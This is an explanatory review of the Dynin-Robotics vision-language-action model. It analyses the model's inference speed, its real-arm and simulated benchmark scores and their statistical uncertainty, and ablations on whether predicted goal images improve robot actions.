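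*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines inference delay as the time from taking an image to having the corresponding actions ready. A robot that waits for its network can move without pauses only if this delay is shorter than the time for one action, which the paper considers practically unattainable. The robot can instead compute the next chunk of actions while carrying out the current one. With a delay of 130 milliseconds, Dynin-Robotics could do this, because a chunk lasts 333 milliseconds. But it would have to take the new image partway through the current chunk, so the arm would have moved by the time the new actions were ready.

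Even with this overlap, the slower decoders could not keep up with the arm. With seven-token blocks, a chunk takes 384 milliseconds to compute, slightly longer than the arm takes to carry it out. With the base decoder, a task that needs ten seconds of movement, or 30 chunks, would need almost two minutes of computing. The team doesn't say which decoder or chip controlled the real arm.

A working robot also has delays that the B200 test leaves out, including taking the image, sending data between computers and moving the arm. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports some of these delays for another model, π0.5. With the model running on a separate computer, network traffic, image resizing and other overhead added 11 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 42 for a mobile one.

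### The low figure for π0.5

The speed comparison in the Dynin-Robotics paper lists π0.5 at 7.351 action numbers per second on the B200. Taken literally, this is about one action per second, or 4.8 seconds for five actions. That speed would make π0.5 slower than Dynin-Robotics' base decoder and 37 times slower than the version with 35-token blocks.

This conflicts with Physical Intelligence's own measurements. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, π0.5 took 97 milliseconds to generate a chunk on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That time includes an extra calculation that makes successive chunks join smoothly. Overhead brought the total to 109 milliseconds for the stationary robot and 139 for the mobile one.

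Software differences can explain only part of the gap. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports 314 milliseconds for π0.5 on the same kind of card without compilation, a standard way to speed up code. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that compilation and storing repeated inputs cut another robot policy's time from 515 to 283 milliseconds on an older card. Such settings can change the speed by a factor of two or three, but 4.8 seconds is about 50 times as long as 97 milliseconds.

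A mix-up of units is more likely. If 7.351 is the number of chunks per second, each chunk took 136 milliseconds, which is close to Physical Intelligence's figures. The paper lists OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, at 19.114, which would mean 52 milliseconds per chunk, a plausible time for a model that predicts all its actions in one pass. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, because the paper labels both figures as action numbers per second.

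If it is right, π0.5 and the fastest version of Dynin-Robotics need about the same time per chunk, 136 and 130 milliseconds. With five actions per chunk, π0.5 would produce 257 action numbers per second and Dynin-Robotics 269. If π0.5's chunks were longer, it would produce more than Dynin-Robotics. The 29-fold speedup is unaffected, because it compares Dynin-Robotics only with its own base decoder.

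## Tests on a real robot arm

The Seoul team adapted Dynin-Robotics and its four rivals to the same set of tasks and ran all five on one Franka Research 3 arm in one workspace. According to WATTBA, the scenes were arranged in the lab beforehand, and the researchers obtained the rivals' scores themselves. The paper doesn't report how many demonstrations each model learned from, or whether all five learned from the same ones.

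### The four task conditions

There were three kinds of task, one of them in two versions:

- In fruit placement, the arm had to pick out the fruit named in the instruction and put it at a target.
- In cube sorting, it had to put colored cubes into boxes of the same color.
- In cube stacking, it had to build a stable stack of four cubes, in any order.
- In color-ordered stacking, it had to build the same kind of stack in the order the instruction gave.

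A trial counted as a failure if the arm stacked only three of the four cubes. In the color-ordered version, stacking all four with two colors swapped also counted as a failure.

Stacking is hard partly because a four-cube stack takes three successful placements in a row. Dynin-Robotics completed 62.0% of its stacks when the cubes could go in any order. If each placement had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be about 85%. A model with an 88% chance per placement would complete 68% of its stacks, so a small difference in precision produces a larger one in the score.

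### The scores

| Model | Fruit placement | Cube sorting | Stacking, any order | Stacking, instructed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | 97.5% | 85.5% | 62.0% | **68.5%** | **78.4%** |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | **98.0%** | **87.0%** | **67.5%** | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 91.0% | 78.0% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 73.0% |
| Mimic-Video | 96.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 71.1% |

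Cosmos Policy had the best score in three of the four conditions. Dynin-Robotics was second in fruit placement and cube sorting, and fourth of five in free stacking. It has the highest overall average because it beat Cosmos Policy by 26.5 percentage points in color-ordered stacking. Over the other three conditions, Cosmos Policy averages 84.2%, Dynin-Robotics and Mimic-Video 81.7%, π0.5 81.2% and GR00T-N1.6 76.2%.

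The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how much color-ordered stacking counts, and a different choice of tasks could have put Cosmos Policy first.

Requiring a particular order lowered Cosmos Policy's score by 25.5 points and Mimic-Video's by 24.5. The other three models scored at least as well when the order was required as when it wasn't. These results fit the idea that policies built on video models are weaker at following language. But Cosmos Policy and Mimic-Video both start from the same video model, Cosmos-Predict2, so the drops may come from that model rather than from using video models in general.

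It's also unclear why their failed attempts went wrong. A fallen stack would suggest trouble with the movement, and a stable stack in the wrong order would suggest trouble with the instruction, but the paper doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't list the color sequences. Four different colors allow 24 orders. If the tests covered all of them equally, a policy that ignored the requested order would get it right in about 4% of its finished stacks, compared with half if there were only two orders.

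π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 scored 64.0% and 63.5% on color-ordered stacking without predicting any image. A policy evidently doesn't need a goal image to follow the order about as well as Dynin-Robotics did. Its starting model had already learned a great deal of language, which could explain much of its lead over the video-based policies.

### Could the lead over π0.5 be chance?

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts or error bars for these tests. All 20 scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 attempts per condition. A score of 96.5% is 193 successes in 200 attempts, and no smaller number of attempts gives exactly that score.

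Two hundred attempts for each of five models in four conditions would make 4,000 attempts. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark for testing robot policies in the real world, some 800 attempts of 90 seconds each took over 20 hours. At that pace, 4,000 attempts would take about 100 hours. That is feasible, but it would be odd to run such a large experiment without mentioning its size. The Dynin-Robotics team may have made fewer attempts if it rounded the scores to the nearest half point.

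Suppose there were 200 attempts per condition, all independent of one another. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from its true value by chance, is then easy to calculate. For the difference between two models' averages, it is:

SE = ¼ · √( Σ_c [p_c(1 − p_c) + q_c(1 − q_c)] / n )

Here p_c and q_c are the two models' success rates in condition c, and n is the number of attempts per condition. For Dynin-Robotics and π0.5, the sum over the four conditions is 1.233. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.0785, and a quarter of that is 0.0196, or about 2 percentage points.

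The 1.5-point lead is smaller than this standard error. If the two models were equally good, about 44% of such experiments would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction. The table applies the same method to other comparisons. If an interval includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

| Dynin-Robotics compared with | Difference in points | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
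|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, average | +1.5 | 2.0 | −2.3 to +5.3 |
| Cosmos Policy, average | +4.8 | 1.9 | +1.0 to +8.5 |
| GR00T-N1.6, average | +5.4 | 2.0 | +1.4 to +9.4 |
| Mimic-Video, average | +7.3 | 2.0 | +3.4 to +11.1 |
| π0.5, color-ordered stacking | +4.5 | 4.7 | −4.8 to +13.8 |
| Cosmos Policy, color-ordered stacking | +26.5 | 4.8 | +17.1 to +35.9 |
| Cosmos Policy, free stacking | −5.5 | 4.8 | −14.8 to +3.8 |

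On these assumptions, Dynin-Robotics and π0.5 are statistically tied, both on average and on color-ordered stacking. Cosmos Policy's leads over Dynin-Robotics in the other three conditions could also be due to chance. The gap between the two models on color-ordered stacking is larger than chance would likely explain. Even with 50 attempts per condition, its standard error would be 9.6 points, a little over a third of the gap.

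Dynin-Robotics did 6.5 points better when it had to stack cubes in a given order than when any order would do, even though a required order only adds a way to fail. Chance may also explain this difference, which has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Another possible explanation is that the instruction specifies which cube comes next, whereas with a free order the model has to choose.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.5 points, the test would need far more attempts, about 2,700 per model in each condition, or nearly 11,000 in total.

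Small leads are a common problem in this field. In a test reported in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T-N1.5 repeatedly attempted a simulated kitchen task in the same scenes. Only the random noise from which the model generates its actions changed, yet the average success rate still fluctuated by 2–3% after many runs. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes another group's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

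### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every attempt as independent, which is probably too optimistic. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that attempts can be correlated when they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. If the afternoon sun made the cubes harder to tell apart during 40 attempts by one model, those attempts would provide much less information than 40 spread over several days, and the true uncertainty would be larger than 2 points.

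The choice of which saved version of a network to test can also bias its score. Performance goes up and down during training, and a team that tests several versions and reports the best one will tend to pick a lucky result. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on collecting demonstrations for mobile robots, tested three versions of each policy, with 20 attempts per task, and acknowledges that reporting the best of the three raises the scores. For a policy that succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, it gives a 95% interval from 64.0% to 94.8%, and adds that the interval doesn't cover the selection effect or differences between training runs.

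The Dynin-Robotics paper doesn't explain how the team chose the model versions it ran on the arm. If the team tried several versions of its own model but only one of each rival, the comparison would favor Dynin-Robotics. There's no sign that this happened, but even a slight advantage would matter when the lead is 1.5 points.

More attempts would make the Seoul team's scores more precise, but the scores would still apply only to its own table, cubes and fruit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's true performance as its average over a range of environments, with different objects, lighting, backgrounds and starting positions. A confidence interval for that average is valid only if the tests sample from that range.

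### How many attempts a comparison needs

Many robot papers use far fewer than 200 attempts. The May 2026 robot model Being-H0.7, for example, had 20 attempts per task for each method (*Being-H0.7*, 2026). According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 30 points in either direction with ten attempts, and about 10 points with 100. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 attempts per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points.

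*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise calls for about 100 real attempts to report a single success rate. Two hundred attempts would therefore be more than enough to report that Dynin-Robotics completes roughly two-thirds of its ordered stacks, but it is much harder to show that it outperforms a model that does almost as well.

It can help to match the attempts by having the operator run both models from one starting layout of the cubes before moving on to the next. Only the layouts where one model succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses exactly these cases.

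On color-ordered stacking, Dynin-Robotics' 68.5% success rate and π0.5's 64.0% would be 137 and 128 successes in 200 attempts each. If both models attempted the same layouts, Dynin-Robotics might have succeeded on nine where π0.5 failed, and never the reverse. A result that one-sided would have a probability of about 0.4% if the models were equally good. But if Dynin-Robotics alone succeeded on 49 layouts and π0.5 alone on 40, the probability of a difference of nine or more in either direction would be about 40%. Both cases produce the same success rates, so the published table can't be used to tell which occurred.

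The review estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference with the usual reliability. That many pairs would have been enough to detect the gap between Dynin-Robotics and Cosmos Policy on color-ordered stacking.

Researchers can also save attempts by checking the results as they come in. Sequential tests set a stricter standard for early results, because stopping as soon as one model is ahead would produce many false winners. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a sequential test that needed up to 70% fewer attempts than a fixed-size experiment. It told policies apart faster when the researchers scored partial progress instead of only success or failure. In the stacking tests, a progress score could count the correctly placed cubes, which would also help show why the video-based policies failed.

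### Keeping the comparison fair

An operator who knows which model is running can unintentionally influence the result, for example by placing a cube at a slightly easier angle or being generous about whether a stack is stable. Several teams now hide this information from the operator. In the tests for *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which used two Franka arms of the same type as the Seoul team's, the operator didn't know which policy was in control. All the policies ran in random order from one starting arrangement before the operator set up the next, so gradual changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention affected them about equally.

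*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) describes an especially careful test of five policies on a real robot arm. The researchers ran each policy three times on each of 28 starting layouts, for 420 attempts in total, using reference photographs to restore the layouts. They excluded five other layouts before scoring because they couldn't reproduce them reliably. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole layouts instead of single attempts, because attempts from the same layout are likely to have similar results.

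The Dynin-Robotics paper doesn't say whether the five models started from matched layouts, in what order they ran, or whether the operator knew which one was running. Publishing each attempt's result, as the *VLA-REPLICA* team did with a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, would let others check some of this.

### Tests by outside laboratories

Even a blind, matched test has a limitation when a model's builders choose the tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, left that choice to evaluators at seven universities. All of them used the DROID platform, a Franka Panda arm on a movable table with a standard set of cameras. A comparison works as follows:

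1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator access to them without their names.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.

The software then combines the preferences into a ranking. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that policy A beats policy B with this probability:

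P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's strength is 0.5 higher than B's, A should win about 62% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to estimate how difficult each type of task is and which policies do unusually well or badly on it. Without this extension, a policy like Cosmos Policy, which is strong at free stacking and weak at ordered stacking, could move up or down the ranking depending on which tasks the evaluators chose.

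RoboArena collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the method, the researchers also ran all the policies on all the tasks, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and used the results as a reference ranking. With the same number of attempts, the crowd-sourced ranking came closer to this reference than conventional testing at a single site did. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticizes the project for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of attempts per policy, so the order of closely ranked policies is also uncertain.

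If the Seoul team did make 4,000 attempts, its experiment was almost as large as RoboArena's, but it all took place in one workspace. RoboArena's experiment covered many scenes and tasks, so its results are a better guide to general ability.

Two of Dynin-Robotics' rivals have since appeared in another comparison on the DROID platform. *ScaleEvals* (November 2026) tests π0.5, GR00T-N1.6, its successor GR00T-N1.7 and two other policies, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, but not Dynin-Robotics. Each policy gets the same starting scene and the same amount of time. The robot then keeps attempting tasks without a person resetting the scene, while acrylic barriers keep the objects within its reach.

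A test on the DROID platform would measure how well the model works in scenes it wasn't adapted to, whereas the 78.4% in the Seoul experiment came from a version trained for one workspace. Dynin-Robotics was pretrained partly on the DROID recordings, so a version for that platform seems feasible.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tests, includes eight tasks in which the instruction is new but the skills it needs appear in the training data in other contexts. Color-ordered stacking could test the same thing if some color sequences were left out of the demonstrations. The Seoul team doesn't say whether it left any out. If every tested sequence also appeared in training, the 68.5% shows that the model can carry out familiar sequences, but not that it can follow any sequence someone asks for.

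### No test without the goal image

The paper doesn't report an action-only run on the real arm or say which of the six decoding modes produced the scores, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the predicted image helped.

In a suitable experiment, the arm would attempt the task once in each mode from each starting layout, in random order, and the operator wouldn't know which mode was running. The action-only runs would need to start with the same pause that generating the picture causes, so that the operator couldn't tell them apart. With 200 layouts per condition, this would take 1,600 attempts and no new training.

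Color-ordered stacking would be the most informative condition, since a correct picture of the finished stack shows the whole color sequence.

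## Tests in simulation

In a simulator, software computes how the arm and the objects move, so a team can run thousands of attempts without anyone resetting the table between them. Lee and colleagues used simulation to compare Dynin-Robotics with a wider range of models than they had tested on the real arm, and to find out which parts of its training mattered.

### LIBERO

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built their benchmark to study robots that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Later teams mostly use it as an ordinary test of skill, with 40 tasks in four groups of ten:

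- **Spatial.** The arm puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, so it has to pick the right one by its position.
- **Object.** Each task has a different object to pick up and put down.
- **Goal.** The objects and their layout stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- **Long.** Each task takes several steps.

Every task comes with 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm. The simulator determines success by checking conditions such as whether the drawer is open or the bowl is on the plate.

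Dynin-Robotics averaged 98.1%. The table compares it with some of the models Lee and colleagues list, including ABot-M0, a vision-language-action model from February 2026 with about half as many parameters.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.9% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
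| MMaDA-VLA | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 97.7% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of which model is better. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses 50 starting scenes for each task, or 2,000 attempts in all. ABot-M0's lead over Dynin-Robotics would then be about ten more successes. With one such run for each model, the standard error of the difference would be 0.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the lead. Lee and colleagues don't give their number of attempts, but they probably averaged several runs, because no whole number of successes in 500 attempts gives 98.9%.

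A couple of difficult tasks can also decide the ranking. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 33 failures in 2,000 attempts, 11 of them in two tasks that involve drawers. Those 11 failures lower the success rate by 0.55 percentage points, more than the gap between ABot-M0 and Dynin-Robotics. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models with the same procedure, and their averages all fell between 96.5% and 98.1%.

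The tested scenes also closely resemble the demonstrations, so a policy may succeed largely by repeating what a demonstrator did in a similar situation. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) proposes measuring this with an untrained policy, which searches the demonstrations for moments that look like the current one and combines the actions that followed them. A high score on tasks that the untrained policy can do is not evidence of a more general ability.

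Newer models have scored higher than every model in the table. *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 99.0%, and *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists QuoVLA at 99.6%.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder version of the benchmark that keeps the tasks but alters the scenes. It contains 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change. One is the camera position, which can be twice as far from the scene. Another is the layout, which can change by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the object the arm has to pick up.

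Lee and colleagues ran their LIBERO version of Dynin-Robotics on these variants without further training. Its average fell from 98.1% to 73.0%.

| What changes | Dynin-Robotics | ABot-M0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 59.8% | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| The arm's starting pose | 48.2% | 67.9% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.0% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 83.5% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
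| Background textures | 84.6% | 91.6% | 93.3% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 78.2% | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 71.8% | 82.6% | 74.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 81.6% | 71.4% |

ABot-M0 scores higher than Dynin-Robotics in every row, by only 0.6 points when the camera moves and by as much as 19.7 points when the arm starts in a different pose. Dynin-Robotics is only slightly ahead of OpenVLA-OFT on average, and OpenVLA-OFT, a model from early 2025, scores higher when the lighting, background or layout changes.

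Dynin-Robotics gets no reading of the arm's position, which may partly explain the 48.2%. It can't be the only reason, because π0 receives the arm's joint angles and scored only 6.0% on the same variants.

Broader training data can fix some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Scores from models trained this way aren't comparable with the 73.0%, which measures how well a policy handles changes that weren't in its training data.

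Other models without that extra training score considerably higher than Dynin-Robotics. *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5%. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (July 2026) reports 89.6%, with 84.8% for camera changes and 85.5% for changes to the robot. Both describe single models that combine understanding, image prediction and control, as Dynin-Robotics does, so that design does not necessarily lead to a lower score. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* reports 80.2% for its own model, PatchWAM, and 91.8% after training on altered scenes.

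π0.5, the closest rival on the real arm, is missing from the Seoul team's LIBERO-Plus comparison. *ΔWAM* (2026) gives its own model 87.8%, which is 2.1 points more than π0.5, and so puts π0.5 at 85.7%. Those figures follow training on the benchmark's "official demonstrations", which may include altered scenes.

Teams also calculate the average slightly differently. Lee and colleagues give the seven kinds of change equal weight, while the overall score in *ELMO* (2026) counts each of the 10,030 variants equally. OpenVLA-OFT gets 71.4% by the first method and 69.6% by the second, so the choice matters for a gap of two points but not for one of nine or more.

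High LIBERO scores are a poor guide to LIBERO-Plus scores. *GreenWAM* (2026) cites scores for Fast-WAM of 97.6% on LIBERO and 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus. The drop was smaller for ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) tested with a different vision-language model, getting 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus.

### Does a robust score mean the model follows language?

Dynin-Robotics' best result on LIBERO-Plus, 85.0%, is for reworded instructions. A policy that ignores the instruction will also cope well with rewording, so this result is not clear evidence that the model understands language.

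When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. The scene alone was enough to identify the task. They then changed the target, for example asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had always shown the arm picking up the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object. The published work on Dynin-Robotics includes neither test, so the model's 85.0% score could reflect language understanding, familiarity with the scenes or some of both.

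*VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a better test. Its 100 kinds of task are based on everyday requests, many of which leave the robot to work out what the person wants. One requires knowing that the tulip is the national flower of the Netherlands.

The Seoul team used two of these tasks. In SelectFruit, the arm has to pick out the right fruit as the objects and their arrangement vary. In InsertFlower, it has to grasp a flower, line it up and insert it, which demands more precision. The team trained the models only on direct instructions, which name the target. The tests also included shifted instructions, which were either descriptions that require common sense or indirect paraphrases. The shifted score is the average of the scores on these two kinds.

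During the first 30,000 steps of post-training, Dynin-Robotics did much better than Mimic-Video at selecting fruit. At inserting flowers, it was competitive with both Mimic-Video and π0.5, but the models' ranking changed with the type of instruction and the amount of training.

### Replacing the instruction with random text

To see how much π0.5 and Mimic-Video depended on the instruction, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a random string of the same length and left everything else alone. They recorded both the success rate and VLABench's progress score, which gives partial credit:

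PS = 0.2 · (correct targets / all targets) + 0.8 · (completed steps / all steps)

If a robot chooses the right fruit and the right container but completes only one of two steps, it scores 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6.

| Model and task | Success, real instruction | Success, random text | Progress, real instruction | Progress, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, flower | 32% | 16% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| π0.5, fruit | 64% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
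| Mimic-Video, flower | 18% | 28% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mimic-Video, fruit | 8% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

π0.5 lost 16 points on flowers and 30 on fruit, about half its successes in each case. It was evidently using the instruction, but it could still complete a fair number of attempts without one, perhaps by picking an object and happening to choose correctly.

Mimic-Video did no worse with random text than with the real instruction, which suggests that it made little use of the instruction. But its success rate on fruit was only 8%, so it could have fallen by at most 8 points. The progress scores are more informative because they were well above zero and still didn't fall. On fruit, Mimic-Video with the real instruction had the same progress score as π0.5 with random text.

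All eight success rates are even percentages, which suggests that each is based on 50 attempts. If so, π0.5's loss on fruit is about three times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance. Its loss on flowers is just under twice the standard error, and Mimic-Video's ten-point gain on flowers could easily be due to chance.

Random text is also unlike anything in the network's training, so it could disrupt the arm's movements for reasons unrelated to losing the instruction. Naming a different fruit in the same scene, as Fei and colleagues did with the tomato sauce, would avoid that problem and show whether the arm goes to the newly named target.

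The results match those on the real arm, where Mimic-Video did far worse when it had to stack cubes in a stated order. But the comparison doesn't include Dynin-Robotics, so the team's case that Dynin-Robotics uses language depends on the shifted instructions.

### What robot pretraining added

Lee and colleagues also used the two VLABench tasks to test their training method. In one experiment, they skipped pretraining on the 48 robot datasets and post-trained Dynin-Omni directly. The versions with and without this pretraining each had 70,000 steps of post-training.

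| Training | Direct instructions | Shifted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without robot pretraining | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| With robot pretraining | 49.6% | 47.3% |

This is by far the largest effect in any of the team's experiments. Without pretraining, Dynin-Omni had to learn what the action tokens meant only from the demonstrations for two tasks.

The pretrained version also had much more training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the other version would have done with more. Cosmos Policy lost only 3.9 points in simulation without its early video training. The benchmarks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that learning control from scratch is possible, and that 70,000 steps were too few for Dynin-Omni to do it.

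The experiment also doesn't show which part of pretraining helped. The team trained the network on all four tasks using the same recordings, so the benefit could have come from predicting the actions in 1.3 million trajectories, with the images adding little. Testing this would require pretraining a version on actions only, and the paper doesn't report doing so.

### Adding the other three tasks

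The team came closest to that test in post-training. They trained several versions from the same pretrained network, the first only to produce actions and each later one with one more task added. Every version was trained for 70,000 steps in total, so each added task left fewer steps for actions.

| Tasks in post-training | Share of examples for actions | Direct instructions | Shifted instructions | Change in shifted score |
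|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 100% | 47.2% | 33.9% | |
| Plus next-frame prediction | 80% | 46.0% | 39.5% | +5.7 |
| Plus describing a trajectory in words | 75% | 49.4% | 45.3% | +5.8 |
| Plus goal-image prediction | 65% | 49.6% | 47.3% | +2.0 |

Training on the full set of tasks raised success by 13.4 points with shifted instructions, but by only 2.5 points with direct ones. Describing a trajectory helped as much as predicting the next frame, though it made up only 5% of the examples and involves no image generation. The trajectory descriptions may have helped the network connect unfamiliar wording to the right object.

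Goal-image prediction, the ability that has attracted the most attention, improved the score the least. This may be partly because it was added last, when the score had less room to improve. The network had also learned to predict goal images in pretraining, and every version probably kept some of that ability.

Lee and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or any error bars for this experiment. Even with 1,000 attempts per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 2.2 points at this level of success. The final two-point step could therefore be chance, while the total gain of 13.4 points would be much larger than chance is likely to produce. The paper also gives only one result for each version, so differences between training runs add uncertainty.

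A more serious problem is that the team ran all four trained versions with goal-guided joint denoising, which relies on a predicted goal image and next frame. The actions-only version had not been trained to predict either since pretraining. It may have become worse at both during its 70,000 steps of action training, just as Dynin-Omni lost most of its math ability while learning speech. If so, the decoder would have given it poor images.

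The 13.4-point difference may therefore arise because the extra tasks made the network better at choosing actions, or because they kept its pictures good enough for a decoder that depends on them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both may contribute.

The scores with direct instructions are some evidence against the second explanation. If the actions-only version had been drawing useless pictures, its success rate with these instructions should have fallen too, but it was within 2.5 points of the full version's. The pictures could still fail mainly when the wording is indirect. A network might still draw a rose in a vase when the instruction says "rose", even if it no longer does so reliably for "the flower that stands for love".

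Testing the actions-only version without pictures would help show whether the extra tasks improved the policy itself. The fully trained version scores 41.4% on shifted instructions without pictures. If the actions-only version scored about the same, the extra tasks would have done little for the policy and helped mostly through the pictures. If it stayed near 33.9%, they would have improved the policy directly.

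Training on fewer action examples might itself have reduced the gap between direct and shifted instructions. All the action examples used direct instructions, and a network that sees fewer of them has less opportunity to overfit to their exact wording. In the full mixture, actions made up 65% of the examples, equivalent to about 45,500 of the 70,000 steps. Training an actions-only version for 45,500 steps would show whether shorter training alone reduces the gap.

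### Bin count and loss weights

The team also varied the number of bins into which the software rounds each movement.

| Bins | Correct bin chosen | Average error | Direct instructions | Shifted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75% | 0.09 | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| 32 | 89% | 0.02 | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| 64 | 58% | 0.05 | 32.9% | 29.9% |

The errors are on the rescaled range from −1 to 1. If values are spread evenly within each bin, rounding alone causes an average error of about 0.016 with 32 bins and 0.008 with 64. Most of the error with 64 bins must therefore come from choosing the wrong bin, which is easier to do when the bins are narrow.

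The 16-bin result is odd. Each of the 16 bins covers exactly two of the 32 narrower ones, so a network that picks the right narrow bin 89% of the time would pick the right wide one at least as often. The 16-bin version picked the right bin only 75% of the time. Coarse rounding can't explain that, and the cause may be a training run that went badly or trouble relearning what the tokens mean. The experiment supports using 32 bins for these two tasks with this training method, but is weak evidence that 32 is the best number in general.

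To test the loss weights, Lee and colleagues kept the mixture of examples fixed and changed the weight of the three additional tasks relative to actions. Halving that weight made little difference, with 49.4% success on direct instructions and 45.9% on shifted ones. Doubling it cut success to 38.1% and 36.7%. If all four tasks have the same average loss, doubling the weight lowers the action task's share of the total loss from 65% to 48%.

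The version with doubled weights had the smallest gap of the three between direct and shifted instructions, 1.4 points, because it did badly on both. The version without robot pretraining had a gap of just 2.6 points for the same reason.

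## Whether the predicted picture improves the actions

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the goal image most directly by running one trained network in all six decoding modes on the two VLABench tasks (selecting a fruit and inserting a flower).

| Mode | Direct instructions | Shifted instructions | Shifted score compared with action-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only decoding | 45.8% | 41.4% | |
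| Joint denoising | 46.4% | 40.5% | −0.9 |
| Goal-guided decoding (default) | 45.6% | 38.2% | −3.2 |
| Candidate reranking | 46.3% | 42.0% | +0.6 |
| Goal-guided joint denoising | 49.6% | 47.3% | +5.9 |
| Goal-guided reranking | 48.9% | 47.7% | +6.3 |

Adding only a goal image made almost no difference with direct instructions and lowered success with shifted ones. If the picture helped mainly by clarifying indirect wording, such as "the flower that stands for love", one would expect it to raise success with shifted instructions. The default mode had the lowest shifted score of the six modes.

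The goal image helped only when combined with joint denoising or reranking. The two combinations scored within a point of each other, but reranking takes nearly twice as long.

Four of the modes show how much the effect of the goal image depends on joint denoising. With shifted instructions, the goal image lowered success by 3.2 points without joint denoising and raised it by 6.8 points with it, a difference of 10 points:

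(47.3 − 40.5) − (38.2 − 41.4) = 10.0

The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or error bars for this test. With 1,000 attempts per mode, the 3.2-point loss would be about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. The 5.9-point gain would be 2.7 standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance. With 200 attempts per mode, the gain would be little more than one standard error. Picking the best of five alternatives also tends to favor a lucky result, although two of the five did about equally well here.

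### Why the picture helped only in combination

Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how the predictions are combined, and that the results support using the goal image and the next frame together. They don't identify the cause, and none of the possible explanations has direct evidence.

The simplest explanation is that the goal images were often wrong. If the network misinterprets an indirect instruction and draws the wrong fruit, the policy may reach for that fruit. This would explain why the loss appeared only with shifted instructions. But wrong images can't be the whole explanation, because goal-guided joint denoising starts from a goal image generated in the same way and did much better.

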